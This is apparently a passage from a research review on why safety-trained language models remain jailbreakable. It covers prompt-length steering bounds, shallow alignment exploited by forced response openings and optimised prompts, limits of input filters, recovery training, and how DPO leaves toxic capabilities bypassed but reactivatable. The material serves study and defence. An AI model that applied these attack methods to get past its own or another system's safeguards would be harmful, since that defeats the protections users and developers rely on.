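A prompt could plausibly raise a small remaining probability of bad behavior by including text that the model's well-behaved component rarely produces. Suppose the ill-behaved component produces a certain rude sentence half the time, and the well-behaved one produces it 1% of the time. Seeing that sentence multiplies the odds in favor of the ill-behaved component by 50. If training then reduces the well-behaved component's rate to one in a million, the same sentence multiplies the odds by 500,000. The better the model behaves by default, the more strongly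 bad text indicates that something other than the default produced it.

A larger β could cancel the gain from a smaller α. If training lowers α from e⁻⁴ to e⁻²⁰ but raises β from 2 to 10, the bound with ε = 0.1 falls from about 3.8 sentences to 2.4.

The evidence for the conjecture is thin because it comes from one pair of models and two behaviours. The pre-trained and chat models also received their prompts in different formats, which may explain some of the difference in β. Even if RLHF changed β, it had not made this model easier to misalign overall, since the pre-trained model gave bad replies after a single sentence, when the chat model's replies were still all good.

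Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a related idea in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* by filling prompts with many examples of a behaviour and measuring how quickly the model picked it up. They fitted a curve with separate terms for the behaviour's starting probability and for how much the model learns from each example. In Llama 3.1 8B, instruction tuning had lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought them back. Arora and colleagues conclude that the training changed how likely the model was to show these behaviours at first, not how readily it could learn them from context. This supports the part of the conjecture about α, but gives no sign that the examples became more powerful after training, as a higher β would mean.

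They also ran a controlled version with small models trained from scratch on text from five artificial sources. A little further training on one source mainly shifted the starting probabilities, and larger models needed more of it before the other sources stopped coming back. DPO changed both the starting probabilities and what the models had learned about each source, including the one it was meant to favour. Curves with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data about as well, so these results are compatible with the mixture picture but don't establish it.

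### How evidence adds up in a longer prompt

The basic form of the theorem assumes that every sentence contributes at least β, however many came before it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that later examples count for less. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 examples of yes-or-no answers that fitted a persona, such as a narcissistic or psychopathic one, and measured the probability that the model's next answer would fit too. The probability stayed low at first, rose steeply and then levelled off, as expected of a mixture, but the log-odds grew more slowly than the number of examples.

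A formula with four fitted numbers predicted the model's average behaviour under conditions it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. It also predicted how many examples would switch the model to the persona. Bigelow and colleagues also steered the model's activations towards the persona. Over a moderate range, this added a constant amount to the log-odds, so the model needed fewer examples to switch. An adversary who can alter both the prompt and the activations therefore needs fewer examples and less steering than with either method alone. The tests covered only choices between two or three fixed answers, which are much simpler than a long harmful reply.

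Wolf and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when each new sentence contributes less evidence than the last, as long as the contributions shrink slowly enough for their total to keep growing without limit. The prompt must be longer, however. Suppose n sentences contribute 10√n in total instead of 10n. The prompt for α = e⁻²⁰ then grows from 2.4 sentences to about 5.6, and the prompt for α = e⁻⁴⁰ from 4.4 to about 19. Making bad behaviour rarer therefore helps the developer considerably more than when every sentence contributes equally.

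The argument fails if the total evidence has a ceiling. With a ceiling of 15 and α = e⁻²⁰, the odds of the ill-behaved component cannot rise above e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, however long the prompt is. The experimental results are consistent with continued growth over the prompt lengths tested, but they cannot exclude a ceiling at longer lengths.

### A model that recovers

The condition on γ is the most demanding one, because the ill-behaved component has to stay bad after every prompt. A non-zero probability of bad behaviour is not enough to make a model steerable. For example, suppose a model writes a bad sentence (with a score of −1) 10% of the time and a good one (+1) the rest of the time, whatever text came before. Its average score is then +0.8 after every prompt.

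This model does not satisfy the condition on γ. A component that wrote only bad sentences would give the model a probability of at least α of producing a bad run of any length. But the model's probability of writing n bad sentences in a row is 10⁻ⁿ, which eventually falls below any fixed α. Any component that accounts for the bad sentences must therefore return to writing good ones.

A real model would come close to this if it returned to refusing whenever a context turned harmful, which is the aim of recovery training. It would have to do so in every context an adversary could create, or at least every one that fits in its input. If the training missed some contexts, the theorem could still apply to them. Premise 2 therefore depends on premise 3, that safety training does not cover all reachable contexts.

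### Finding the prompt and fitting it in

The main theorem shows only that a suitable prompt exists. Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long texts from the ill-behaved component will work. With their estimates of β = 20 and σ² = 50, and with α = e⁻²⁰ and ε = 0.1, five sentences drawn at random from that component would succeed at least 90% of the time.

The difficulty is getting text from that component. Wolf and colleagues got it by training a misbehaving copy of the model, but someone who has such a copy doesn't need the prompt. Their experiment is good evidence that short prompts of this kind exist, but much weaker evidence that an adversary who can only send text to the model could find one. Only attack tests can measure how hard that search is on a current model.

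Every model also has a limit on prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues suggest could in theory serve as a guardrail. But at β = 10, a limit of 1,000 sentences would protect a model only if α were below about 10⁻⁴³⁴⁰. If the evidence grew as 10√n, α would still have to be below about 10⁻¹³⁶. A generous limit therefore gives little protection unless the evidence stops accumulating, and a limit short enough to help would make the model useless for long documents.

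### Other impossibility results

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without dividing the model into components. They treat a prompt as a harmful subject plus the wording around it, and let the adversary change only the wording. A model counts as jailbroken if its probability of giving a harmful reply passes a small threshold. Their theorem, "Jailbreak is unavoidable", gives a lower bound on the adversary's chance of success. The bound rises with the number of possible harmful replies relative to safe ones, and with how far the adversary can shift the model's output distribution.

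This is weaker support for premise 2 than the title suggests. Su and colleagues assume that alignment leaves harmful replies possible and that new wording can move the distribution a certain distance towards them, so they assume much of what premise 2 asserts. The theorem also gives no information about models whose training has worked very well. Its lower bound on the adversary's chance of success is 1 − cu, where u is a small number that depends on the adversary's reach and c measures how heavily training has concentrated models beyond that reach. If u is 0.001, the bound is 99% when c is 10 but zero when c is 1,000.

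The KL penalty in RLHF keeps harmful replies possible, so Su and colleagues tested a change to it. For harmful training prompts, they added a safety instruction to the reference model's version, so that the penalty pulled the new model towards safer replies. In a DPO version of this method, the average attack success rate on the HarmBench test set fell only from 42.0% with ordinary DPO to 36.95%. The average covers direct requests and ten kinds of attack. A general helpfulness score fell from 6.8 to 6.6.

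In the more recent *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, Chen, Liu and Cao (2026) look for the weakness inside the network. They represent a prompt as a point in a continuous space and consider small movements away from it. Some movements change how harmful the request appears to the model, and some change whether the model refuses. Ideally, refusal would depend only on harmfulness, and every movement that affected one would affect the other. They define refusal-escape directions as movements that push the model towards answering without changing how harmful the request appears to it.

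Chen and colleagues prove that these directions are the exact sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Some contributions, including those from the layers that rescale activations, disappear only under precise conditions. Otherwise the more flexible attention and feed-forward layers have to cancel them while still supporting ordinary answers. Chen and colleagues call this a conditional trade-off between safety and usefulness. Their argument does not assume an ill-behaved component that stays bad, so it could apply to models that Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not cover. But it concerns small movements in a continuous space, and real prompts consist of whole tokens, so a direction towards answering does not guarantee that any actual text lies far enough along it to produce a harmful reply.

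Developers can also put a filter in front of the model to catch prompts that would steer it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no such filter can work for every model if the filter runs much faster than the model it protects. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model that can do this computation can read a harmful instruction hidden in a puzzle, but a faster filter cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. The result depends on these puzzles being as hard to solve as cryptographers believe.

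Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since it has to solve the puzzle and then obey what it finds. They prove a similar limit for filters that check the model's output, but only where it is hard to judge whether a reply is harmful. Where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is simple to build. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all models, but they don't establish how well a filter works on any particular one. A developer could avoid the main limit on prompt filters by using a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues point out that someone would then have to align the filter.

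## How far into a response safety training reaches

In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training had mainly changed how Llama 2 and Gemma began their replies to harmful requests, and they introduced the term "shallow safety alignment" for this pattern. The models did not reliably return to refusing after a harmful start, an ability that would have put them outside Wolf and colleagues' theorem. A small amount of extra training can help a model refuse later in a reply, but the effect fades as the harmful opening gets longer.

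### What the first tokens decide

Training can make a harmful reply very improbable by lowering the probability of only its first token. In the extreme case Qi and colleagues describe, the first token has probability zero, but if that token is supplied, the model produces the rest of the reply with probability one.

This shortcut works because a pre-trained model can already finish a refusal that has been started for it. Qi and colleagues showed this with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful requests. The pre-trained version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful replies to 68.6% of them. When the researchers made every reply begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. Four other refusal openings lowered it to between 5.4% and 16.4%, and Gemma 7B showed the same pattern. People who write a refusal rarely go on to comply, and the models had learned this from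 their training text. Safety training therefore needs to teach little more than the opening, and the chat version of Llama 2 did open 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Qi and colleagues compared the chat models with their pre-trained versions by computing the KL divergence between their predictions at each token of the same harmful answers. The divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on. They then forced the chat models to begin with the first tokens of those answers and let them continue. Llama 2's attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1% with five tokens and 57.0% with forty, so most of the increase came from the first five.

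Other attacks can exploit the same weakness. Attackers find many optimised prompts by searching only for text that makes a compliant opening likely, and unusual sampling settings can by chance produce a reply that skips the usual refusal.

Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People write the example replies for supervised fine-tuning, and nobody naturally writes a harmful answer that breaks off into a refusal. In RLHF, harmful openings become scarce as the model learns to refuse, so training almost never penalises the text that follows them.

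### Where RLHF applies pressure

*Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* (Young, 2026) formalises the point about RLHF. Each complete reply has a harm score between 0 and 1, and training minimises the average score plus a KL penalty for moving away from the base model. The expected harm after the first t tokens, h(t), is the average score of the finished replies if the model writes the rest itself.

A toy model shows how the expected harm, h(t), behaves. Suppose the first token is a refusal with probability 0.7 or an agreement with probability 0.3. A refusal always leads to a harmless reply. After an agreement, the second token continues towards a harmful reply with probability 0.9 and turns back to a refusal with probability 0.1. Expected harm is 0.27 before the first token, then becomes 0 after a refusal or 0.9 after an agreement. The probability-weighted average of these two values is still 0.27.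 Expected harm is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose average next value always equals its present value.

Young measures how much each position matters by its harm information, the average squared change in h(t) at that position. Changes at different positions are uncorrelated, so the harm information of all positions adds up to the variance of the harm score. In the toy model, the first token accounts for 0.170 of the total 0.197, or about 86%.

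The central theorem concerns the gradient of expected harm, which training follows downhill. The contribution of position t is the average, over the tokens that may come before it, of

Cov( h(t), ∇ log P(token t) )

Here ∇ log P(token t) is the gradient of that token's log-probability, and Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. If expected harm is the same whichever token comes next, h(t) is constant and the position contributes nothing.

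In the toy model, the gradient is 0.189 for the score that controls the first token and 0.027 for the score that controls the second, a seventh as much. One reason is that the second token matters only in the 30% of replies that start with an agreement. As training makes agreement rarer, the gradient for the second score shrinks. If training follows these gradients with no KL penalty, the chance of continuing after an agreement falls only from 90% to about 78% by the time the chance of an agreement has fallen from 30% to 0.1%. The average reply is then about 350 times less harmful, but a forced agreement would still lead to a harmful reply more than three times in four.

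Young defines the harm horizon as the position after which nothing can change the harm score. Beyond it, harm information and the gradient are both zero, so training does not push the model to change what it writes there. Where harm information is small, the gradient can be at most proportional to its square root, so a position with 1% of another's harm information has a gradient ceiling one tenth as high. When the pressure against harm is light, the KL divergence from the base model at each position is at most proportional to the harm information there. This would produce the early peak that Qi and colleagues measured. Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them.

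That conclusion is stronger than the theorem. A language model gives every continuation some probability, so the first k tokens can completely determine the harm score only if the scoring rule ignores everything after them. A sensible judge would not ignore the rest, since a reply that starts by agreeing and then breaks off may be harmless. The exact zero is therefore an idealisation, and real training should produce a weak signal at later positions. Young's paper is also theoretical and does not measure harm information in an actual model.

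A transformer, the type of network behind these models, uses the same weights at every position, so when training adjusts them to change the first token, it also affects later ones. Young proves that these side effects have no correlation with expected harm beyond the horizon, and predicts that they will not help a model recover from a harmful opening. But the proof works only because expected harm is constant there, so nothing could correlate with it. The side effects might still make a refusal more likely after a harmful opening. Young proposes measuring both the KL divergence and the chance of recovery at each position, which would show whether they do.

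Preference data offer some support for the idea that the start of a reply largely determines its score. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, a separate team, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), shortened the replies in three preference datasets and trained reward models on what was left. For one dataset, accuracy on a standard benchmark was 75.9% after training on full replies, 76.4% after training on the first 40% of each reply and 69.9% after training on the first quarter. On the benchmark's safety questions, cutting replies to a quarter reduced accuracy only from 82.2% to 80.3% for that dataset, but by between six and seven points for the other two.

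The same team found that DPO on the first 40% of each reply improved a Llama 3.1 model about as much as DPO on full replies. With only the first quarter, the improvement disappeared. The tests mostly measured general quality. The results suggest that the later part of a reply adds little to the training signal, but that the part that matters can extend hundreds of tokens into a long answer, far beyond the five tokens that were enough to undermine Llama 2.

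### Why DPO might stop early too

Young's gradient formula averages over the model's own replies, which fits RLHF but not DPO. DPO lowers the log-probability of a whole rejected reply, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the loss acts on the two-hundredth token of a harmful answer as directly as on the first. If DPO also produces shallow alignment, something else must weaken its effect on later tokens.

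Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, suggest that safety training has little effect on later tokens because they are too predictable. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a model's tendency to continue a text in the way it began. In their formal version, the base model gives each token in a training reply a probability above 1 − ε after a certain position. A small increase in a token's score raises its log-probability by 1 − p times as much, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.99 for a token with a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for one with a probability of 99%. Training therefore barely changes the probability of tokens the model already expects, whether the aim is to make a refusal more likely or a harmful answer less likely.

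From this, Lyu and colleagues prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO both leave predictions later in a response close to those of the base model. The theorem covers only a limited amount of training, because the learning rate it allows shrinks as the number of steps grows.

The assumption is also much stronger than the measurements support. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the start of both refusals and harmful answers, but typically to around 0.5 rather than close to one. Lyu and colleagues describe this as evidence for a softer version of the assumption. But at a probability of 0.5, the key bound in the proof no longer restricts anything. A token at that level is still pushed about half as hard as a very surprising one, and this difference seems too small to explain the steep fall in KL divergence by itself. In a rejected reply, the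 protection should also weaken during training, because a token becomes easier to push down as it becomes less predictable.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, AAAI-26) gives another reason why gradients are weak at later positions. Early tokens feed into every later prediction, so many terms in the loss affect the computations behind them, while a late token affects mainly its own term. Bach and colleagues argue that safety training therefore starts to change the whole reply but doesn't finish changing the later part.

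To find the unfinished parts, the researchers looked for tokens to which a pre-trained model gave more probability than an aligned one. After harmful requests with forced openings, they counted about 45 such tokens at each early position and 35 at later ones, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless contexts. This is weak evidence about safety because the most common of these tokens were punctuation and formatting, and the two models came from different Llama releases, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety training.

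Their intervention is more informative. While Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was writing, they penalised each of these tokens in proportion to how much more the pre-trained model favoured it. The success rate of attacks that forced the first four tokens of the response fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of general ability. The penalty exaggerates differences that post-training had already made, so post-training must have left some useful signal just beyond the opening, which a weak gradient would explain better than a zero gradient.

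Developers can also extend DPO's effect further into a response without changing its loss. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) sorted preference pairs from easy to hard and trained in three stages, replacing the reference model after each. They tested this on three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, starting from versions without safeguards. Compared with ordinary DPO on the same data, the method lowered the average success rate of five kinds of attack, including forced openings, by 16.5 percentage points, with almost no over-refusal. Kumar and colleagues also report that it extended safety alignment beyond the first few tokens.

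Replacing the reference model made the gap between the probabilities of safe and unsafe replies jump each time. DPO's gradient shrinks as this gap grows relative to the reference model's, so a new reference restores the gradient to full strength. Young's claim that better optimisation cannot deepen alignment therefore looks too strong for DPO, even if it is nearly right for RLHF.

Poor data may be another reason why ordinary DPO affects only the early part of a response. Kumar and colleagues found that 82.2% of the preferred replies in one widely used safety dataset were themselves unsafe, because the label showed only which of two replies was safer. In another dataset, 87.2% of the rejected replies were safe. Training on such pairs does little to reduce the probability of harmful text at any position. Kumar and colleagues removed these pairs before comparing the methods.

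### Training a model to recover

To fix this, Qi and colleagues created training examples that people do not naturally write. They took 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained Llama 2's chat model to refuse immediately, and otherwise they trained it to refuse after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The resulting text is incoherent, with an apology in the middle of a set of instructions, but it covers the situation that ordinary safety data leave out. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on harmless instructions paired with its own earlier replies.

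The attack success rates before and after this training were:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forced opening, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Forced opening, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Forced opening, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Forced opening, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised prompts, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised prompts, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Changed sampling, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
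| Changed sampling, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, so the training reached further into the reply. The model lost little usefulness, as its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Optimised prompts still worked nearly a fifth of the time. If these prompts only produced a harmful opening, a model that recovers from such openings should have resisted the prompts almost as well as it resists the openings. They probably also affect how the model continues, in ways the recovery examples did not cover.

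According to Young's theory, recovery training works because the harmful openings come from outside the model's own replies, so training can act in contexts the model would almost never reach by itself. Lyu and colleagues' theory also predicts that it works, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is surprising and so produces a large gradient.

Young's version of recovery training adds a penalty when the model fails to produce a recovery token, such as the start of an apology, after a harmful opening. Let p be the probability that the base model produces one at a given position beyond the harm horizon. The best new probability, p*, is then given by

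log( p* / (1 − p*) ) = log( p / (1 − p) ) + β

where β is the strength of the penalty at that position. The penalty thus adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. A shift of 5 multiplies the odds by about 148, which turns a 1% chance of recovery into about 60%. The same shift turns a chance of one in a million into only about 1 in 6,700. Getting from one in a million to an even chance takes a shift of about 13.8.

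Raising the chance of recovery increases the divergence from the base model. Going from 1% to 60% requires a KL divergence of about 2.1 at that position, and going from one in a million to 50% requires about 6.2. If the shift stays the same at every position, the total divergence grows with the length of the reply. Young therefore allows the penalty to shrink with depth, but this weakens protection against long openings. A shift that starts at 5 and shrinks by 1% with each token raises a 1% chance of recovery to only about 6% after 100 tokens.

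In practice, the KL penalty may be much smaller than these figures suggest. It weights each context by how often the model reaches it, and a well-trained model rarely reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so the model can behave very differently there with almost no effect on the average divergence. This would explain why Qi and colleagues saw so little loss of usefulness. The chance of a recovery token is only a rough measure of safety, because a sentence that starts with "I" may go on to refuse or to comply.

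### Longer openings than the training covered

Lyu and colleagues repeated recovery training with harmful openings of 50 tokens and then tested longer ones. The models had learned to recover mainly from openings like those in their training. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, forced openings succeeded 4.2% of the time at 50 tokens, 20.6% at 75 and 29.0% at 100. In Llama 2, the success rate rose from 9.0% at 50 tokens to 20.9% at 100. Further training on ordinary refusals was far less effective, leaving Llama 2's rate above 75% at every length tested.

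In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness with much longer openings. After 500 harmful tokens, the original Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of the time on any of four test sets, while a version with recovery training refused 47% to 61% of the time. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than a quarter of requests after 100 harmful tokens. These figures count only replies with a recognisable refusal phrase in the next 50 tokens, so they exclude later refusals and replies that move away from the harmful subject without refusing.

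The effect of recovery training can also fade when someone trains the model further for harmless purposes. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues fine-tuned their recovery-trained Gemma 2 on ordinary instructions, and after only 50 steps its refusal rate following a 100-token opening fell from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama 2 lose less of its safety under harmless fine-tuning. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Llama 2 could lose less safety and still lose a lot, and Qi and colleagues tested a different model in a different way.

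Zhang, Estornell and colleagues conclude that recovery training moves the point of failure further into the reply, so an adversary can still cause a failure by using a longer opening. Lyu and colleagues found that an adversary can divert the reply even after a long refusal.

Lyu and colleagues therefore search for the point at which the current model is most likely to continue a harmful answer, and train it to return to its refusal from there. This worst-case training gave mixed results against forced openings. With openings of 100 tokens, attacks on Llama 3.1 succeeded 23.1% of the time, compared with 29.0% after ordinary recovery training, but on Gemma 2 they succeeded more often, at 29.2% compared with 22.6%. The effect on optimised prompts was clearer. Their success rate against Llama 2 fell from 34.5% in the original chat model to 2.5%, although this comparison does not show how much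 the worst-case search adds to recovery training.

### Repairs from 2026

Bach and colleagues turned their penalty into a training method, so that a model no longer needs a second model running beside it while it writes. They also trained the model to imitate a teacher that exaggerates the differences between the aligned and pre-trained models. The success rate of attacks that force a reply's opening fell from 90.1% to 14.8% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% in Qwen3 8B, with very little change on general tests. The drop was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, from 85.9% to 44.3%. Of Qwen3's 384 replies after forced openings, the number that explicitly considered safety and ended safely rose from 9 to 196.

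Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so an adversary can control the start of the reasoning as well as the start of the answer. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) extends recovery training to the chain of thought, following an earlier method called RECAP. Half of the training examples begin with misleading reasoning, which leads towards compliance for harmful requests and towards unnecessary refusal for harmless ones. The model has to learn to overrule the misleading reasoning in both cases. The harmless requests matter because a model trained only to return to refusing could learn to refuse whenever its reasoning sounded alarming.

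*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) trains models to respond the same way with and without a forced opening. It measures success by subtracting the compliance rate without the opening from the rate with it. If a model complies with 3% of requests without a forced opening and 45% with one, its score is 42 percentage points. The score separates the opening's effect from compliance that would have happened anyway, so a low score does not show that a model is safe.

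*ShallowDefend* makes the model assess the user's intent before deciding whether to answer. The KL divergence from an unaligned model then spreads over the assessment, peaks around the token that states the decision and fades afterwards. Safety training no longer depends on a few words of apology, but it still acts mainly before the answer. Once the model has stated that it will answer, its predictions converge with those of the unaligned model, so the answer may have little protection if the decision was wrong.

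*Beyond Safe Data* takes a more ambitious approach, adding regular reflections on safety to the pre-training text so that the model learns them along with everything else. The paper describes deep alignment as an open challenge.

### Refusing at any depth

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues check the reply as the model writes it, without changing the model's weights. They found that the tokens marking the start of the assistant's turn carry a strong signal about safety, probably because ordinary safety training teaches models to refuse immediately after them. At regular intervals, their software copies the unfinished reply, adds these tokens to the copy and lets the model start a new turn. If the model then refuses, the software stops the original reply. After 500-token openings, this made Gemma 2 refuse between 79% and 94% of the time.

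A second version of the method skips the extra writing and applies a simple classifier to the model's activations at the added tokens. It stopped at least 99.7% of replies after 500-token openings and stayed near 100% at up to 2,500 tokens in open models from several developers. It also reduced the success rate of optimised and rewritten prompts against Gemma 2 from over 50% to 2%. The classifier wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless requests chosen because they look suspicious. Each check took about 25 milliseconds, and longer replies barely increased that time.

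These results mean that a model can carry information about harm far into a reply without acting on it. The signal at the added tokens became clearer as harmful replies grew longer, because they contained more evidence of harm. *J-Anchor* (2026) similarly reports that during a forced opening, the internal signals associated with refusal weaken while those associated with harmfulness remain detectable. Its method records both sets of signals before the opening, then restores only the part of the refusal signal lost since then. It substantially reduced attack success in four models, with both short and long openings, and had little effect on their behaviour on harmless requests.

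These protections work only if whoever runs the model uses them. A company that serves a model from its own computers can run the checks on every reply, although a few harmful tokens may reach the user before a check stops the text. Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the checks.

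## What safety training changes inside the network

If a model's weights are public, it matters whether a harmful capability is still in them after safety training. Most of the capability remains in the models whose internals researchers have examined. Preference training made small changes across the network that suppressed the unwanted output without removing the parts that produce it. However, the evidence comes from small models, and the best-studied case is abusive language, which is much simpler than dangerous knowledge.

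### How layers add up to a prediction

A transformer converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through its layers in order. Researchers call this list the residual stream. Each layer reads the list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After the last layer, the model compares the final list with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary and gives the highest probabilities to the tokens that match best.

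Each layer makes two additions. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block of several thousand neurons adds its own contributions. A neuron has two lists of weights: a key k, which determines what the neuron responds to, and a value vector v, which is what it adds. If x is the running state, the neuron adds

g( x · k ) v

The product x · k measures how well the state matches the key, and the function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and squeezes negative ones towards zero. In GPT-2, g(2) is about 1.95 and g(−1) is about −0.16, so a neuron whose value vector points towards swear words adds almost twice that vector when x · k is 2, and very little when it is −1. An earlier layer can switch this neuron off by shifting the state, without changing the neuron's weights.

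### Toxic vectors in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* that DPO did something like this in GPT-2 medium, an old model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. They trained a simple classifier that recognised toxic comments from the model's final state with 94% accuracy. They then looked for value vectors pointing the same way as the classifier, and found several that promoted insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the final state lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse.

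For the DPO training, Lee and colleagues built 24,576 preference pairs from Wikipedia sentences, each with an ordinary continuation and a toxic one. Training levelled off after about 6,000 pairs. Toxicity fell to 0.208, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

Training had hardly changed the weights. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same, and every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, scored above 0.99 against its original. The toxic vectors were activated less often because the running state now matched their keys less well. This shift came from small changes to many neurons in earlier layers, most of them almost inactive on these prompts. An inactive neuron in GPT-2 still has a slightly negative activation, so moving its value vector in one direction pushes the state in the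 opposite direction. Each push was negligible, but thousands of them together moved the state away from the toxic neurons' keys.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypassed the toxic vectors rather than removed them. To check, they made a few of those vectors easier to activate, and toxicity went back up to 0.458 without any further training. This is strong evidence that the capability survived in this model, but weaker evidence about how DPO suppressed it, since reactivating a few neurons can bring toxicity back even if quieting them was only a small part of what DPO did.

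### Many small shifts instead of a few quiet neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested whether DPO works mainly by quieting the neurons most aligned with toxicity. They studied GPT-2 medium and three larger models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with values from another run, to set those neurons in the original model to their average activations after DPO. If this explanation were right, the change should have reproduced most of the drop in toxicity.

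Patching the top 256 neurons reproduced only 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The original account fit best in GPT-2, the model Lee and colleagues had studied.

Yang and colleagues instead describe a balance of small shifts across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity, and the rest pushed more. The researchers sorted the neurons that pushed less into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation is normally positive or negative. DPO lowered the activations of neurons pointing towards toxicity and raised those of neurons pointing away. Lee and colleagues' toxic neurons belong to only one of the four groups.

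Patching all four groups brought toxicity down to 0.139 in GPT-2, where DPO itself reached 0.210, and to 0.278 in Llama, where DPO reached 0.241. Some reduction was almost inevitable, because the groups by definition contain every neuron whose push towards toxicity fell, which is more than half the network. A second test is more convincing because it used no information from the DPO model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by just 1% each, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. Toxicity fell at least as far as under DPO in all four models, with a modest loss of text quality.

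The correction changes the mechanism but leaves the capability in place. Yang and colleagues also found the value vectors almost unchanged. They describe the harmful capability as thinly masked and suggest that a small disruption anywhere in the network might bring it back. They did not test this, and the opposite is also plausible, because a shift spread over 100,000 neurons should survive damage to any few of them. This account also depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When they tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, and the four groups no longer made sense.

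### A shift in nearly one direction

A change spread over many neurons can still be simple, because their contributions all end up in the same running state. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO moves this state in almost the same direction for every prompt. They trained Llama 2 7B with DPO on general preference data and compared each prompt's final-layer state before and after training. The individual shifts mostly had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.96 with their average. The second-strongest direction of change was less than a tenth as strong as the first. Adding the shift to the original model's state made replies score as better aligned, and subtracting it from the trained model's state nearly restored the old behaviour.

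Raina and colleagues base their theoretical argument on an effect that Razin and colleagues described for "No" and "Never". Training a model to prefer one token over another pushes its final state along the difference between the two tokens' stored lists. This holds for any training with that aim, not just DPO. Because the direction differs from pair to pair, the algebra does not predict a single shared direction. The claim that one exists therefore depends on the measured cosines, which come mainly from the final layer of small models. Raina and colleagues also froze the token lists during training, so DPO could not have changed them.

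A cosine of 0.92 to 0.96 leaves 8% to 15% of the squared length of each shift in other directions, and this remainder could matter. Adding the same vector to every final state multiplies the odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" by roughly the same factor on every prompt. If the odds of refusal were originally 1 to 1 on a harmful request and 1 to 1,000 on a harmless one, a factor of 50 would make the model refuse the harmful request 98% of the time and the harmless one 5% of the time. A uniform shift can therefore produce selective refusal, but only if the original model was already more likely to refuse the harmful request. Otherwise, the selectivity has to come from the part of the shift that varies between prompts.

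Raina and colleagues go further and say that DPO teaches models to behave but not to believe. Their experiments don't measure belief, and it is unclear what belief would mean for a language model. The paper also credits a well-known jailbreak study to the wrong people, so its figures are worth checking independently.

### How much small weight changes prove

Small weight changes don't prove that the training was shallow. Two weight vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.99 still differ by about 14% of that length. Small changes also add up. If a thousand terms in a sum each move by 0.001 in the same direction, the sum moves by 1, which can be enough to switch a neuron on or off.

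There are also reasons to expect DPO to make small updates whatever it is teaching. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, trace them to the loss. Whatever the gradients of the preferred and rejected replies have in common cancels, and a limited number of pairs determine the direction of training. Their analysis treats the network as approximately linear in its weights, but they found both effects in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In GPT-2, DPO also interfered with other tasks up to 35 times less than supervised fine-tuning did. A small update may just mean that DPO changed no more than it needed to.

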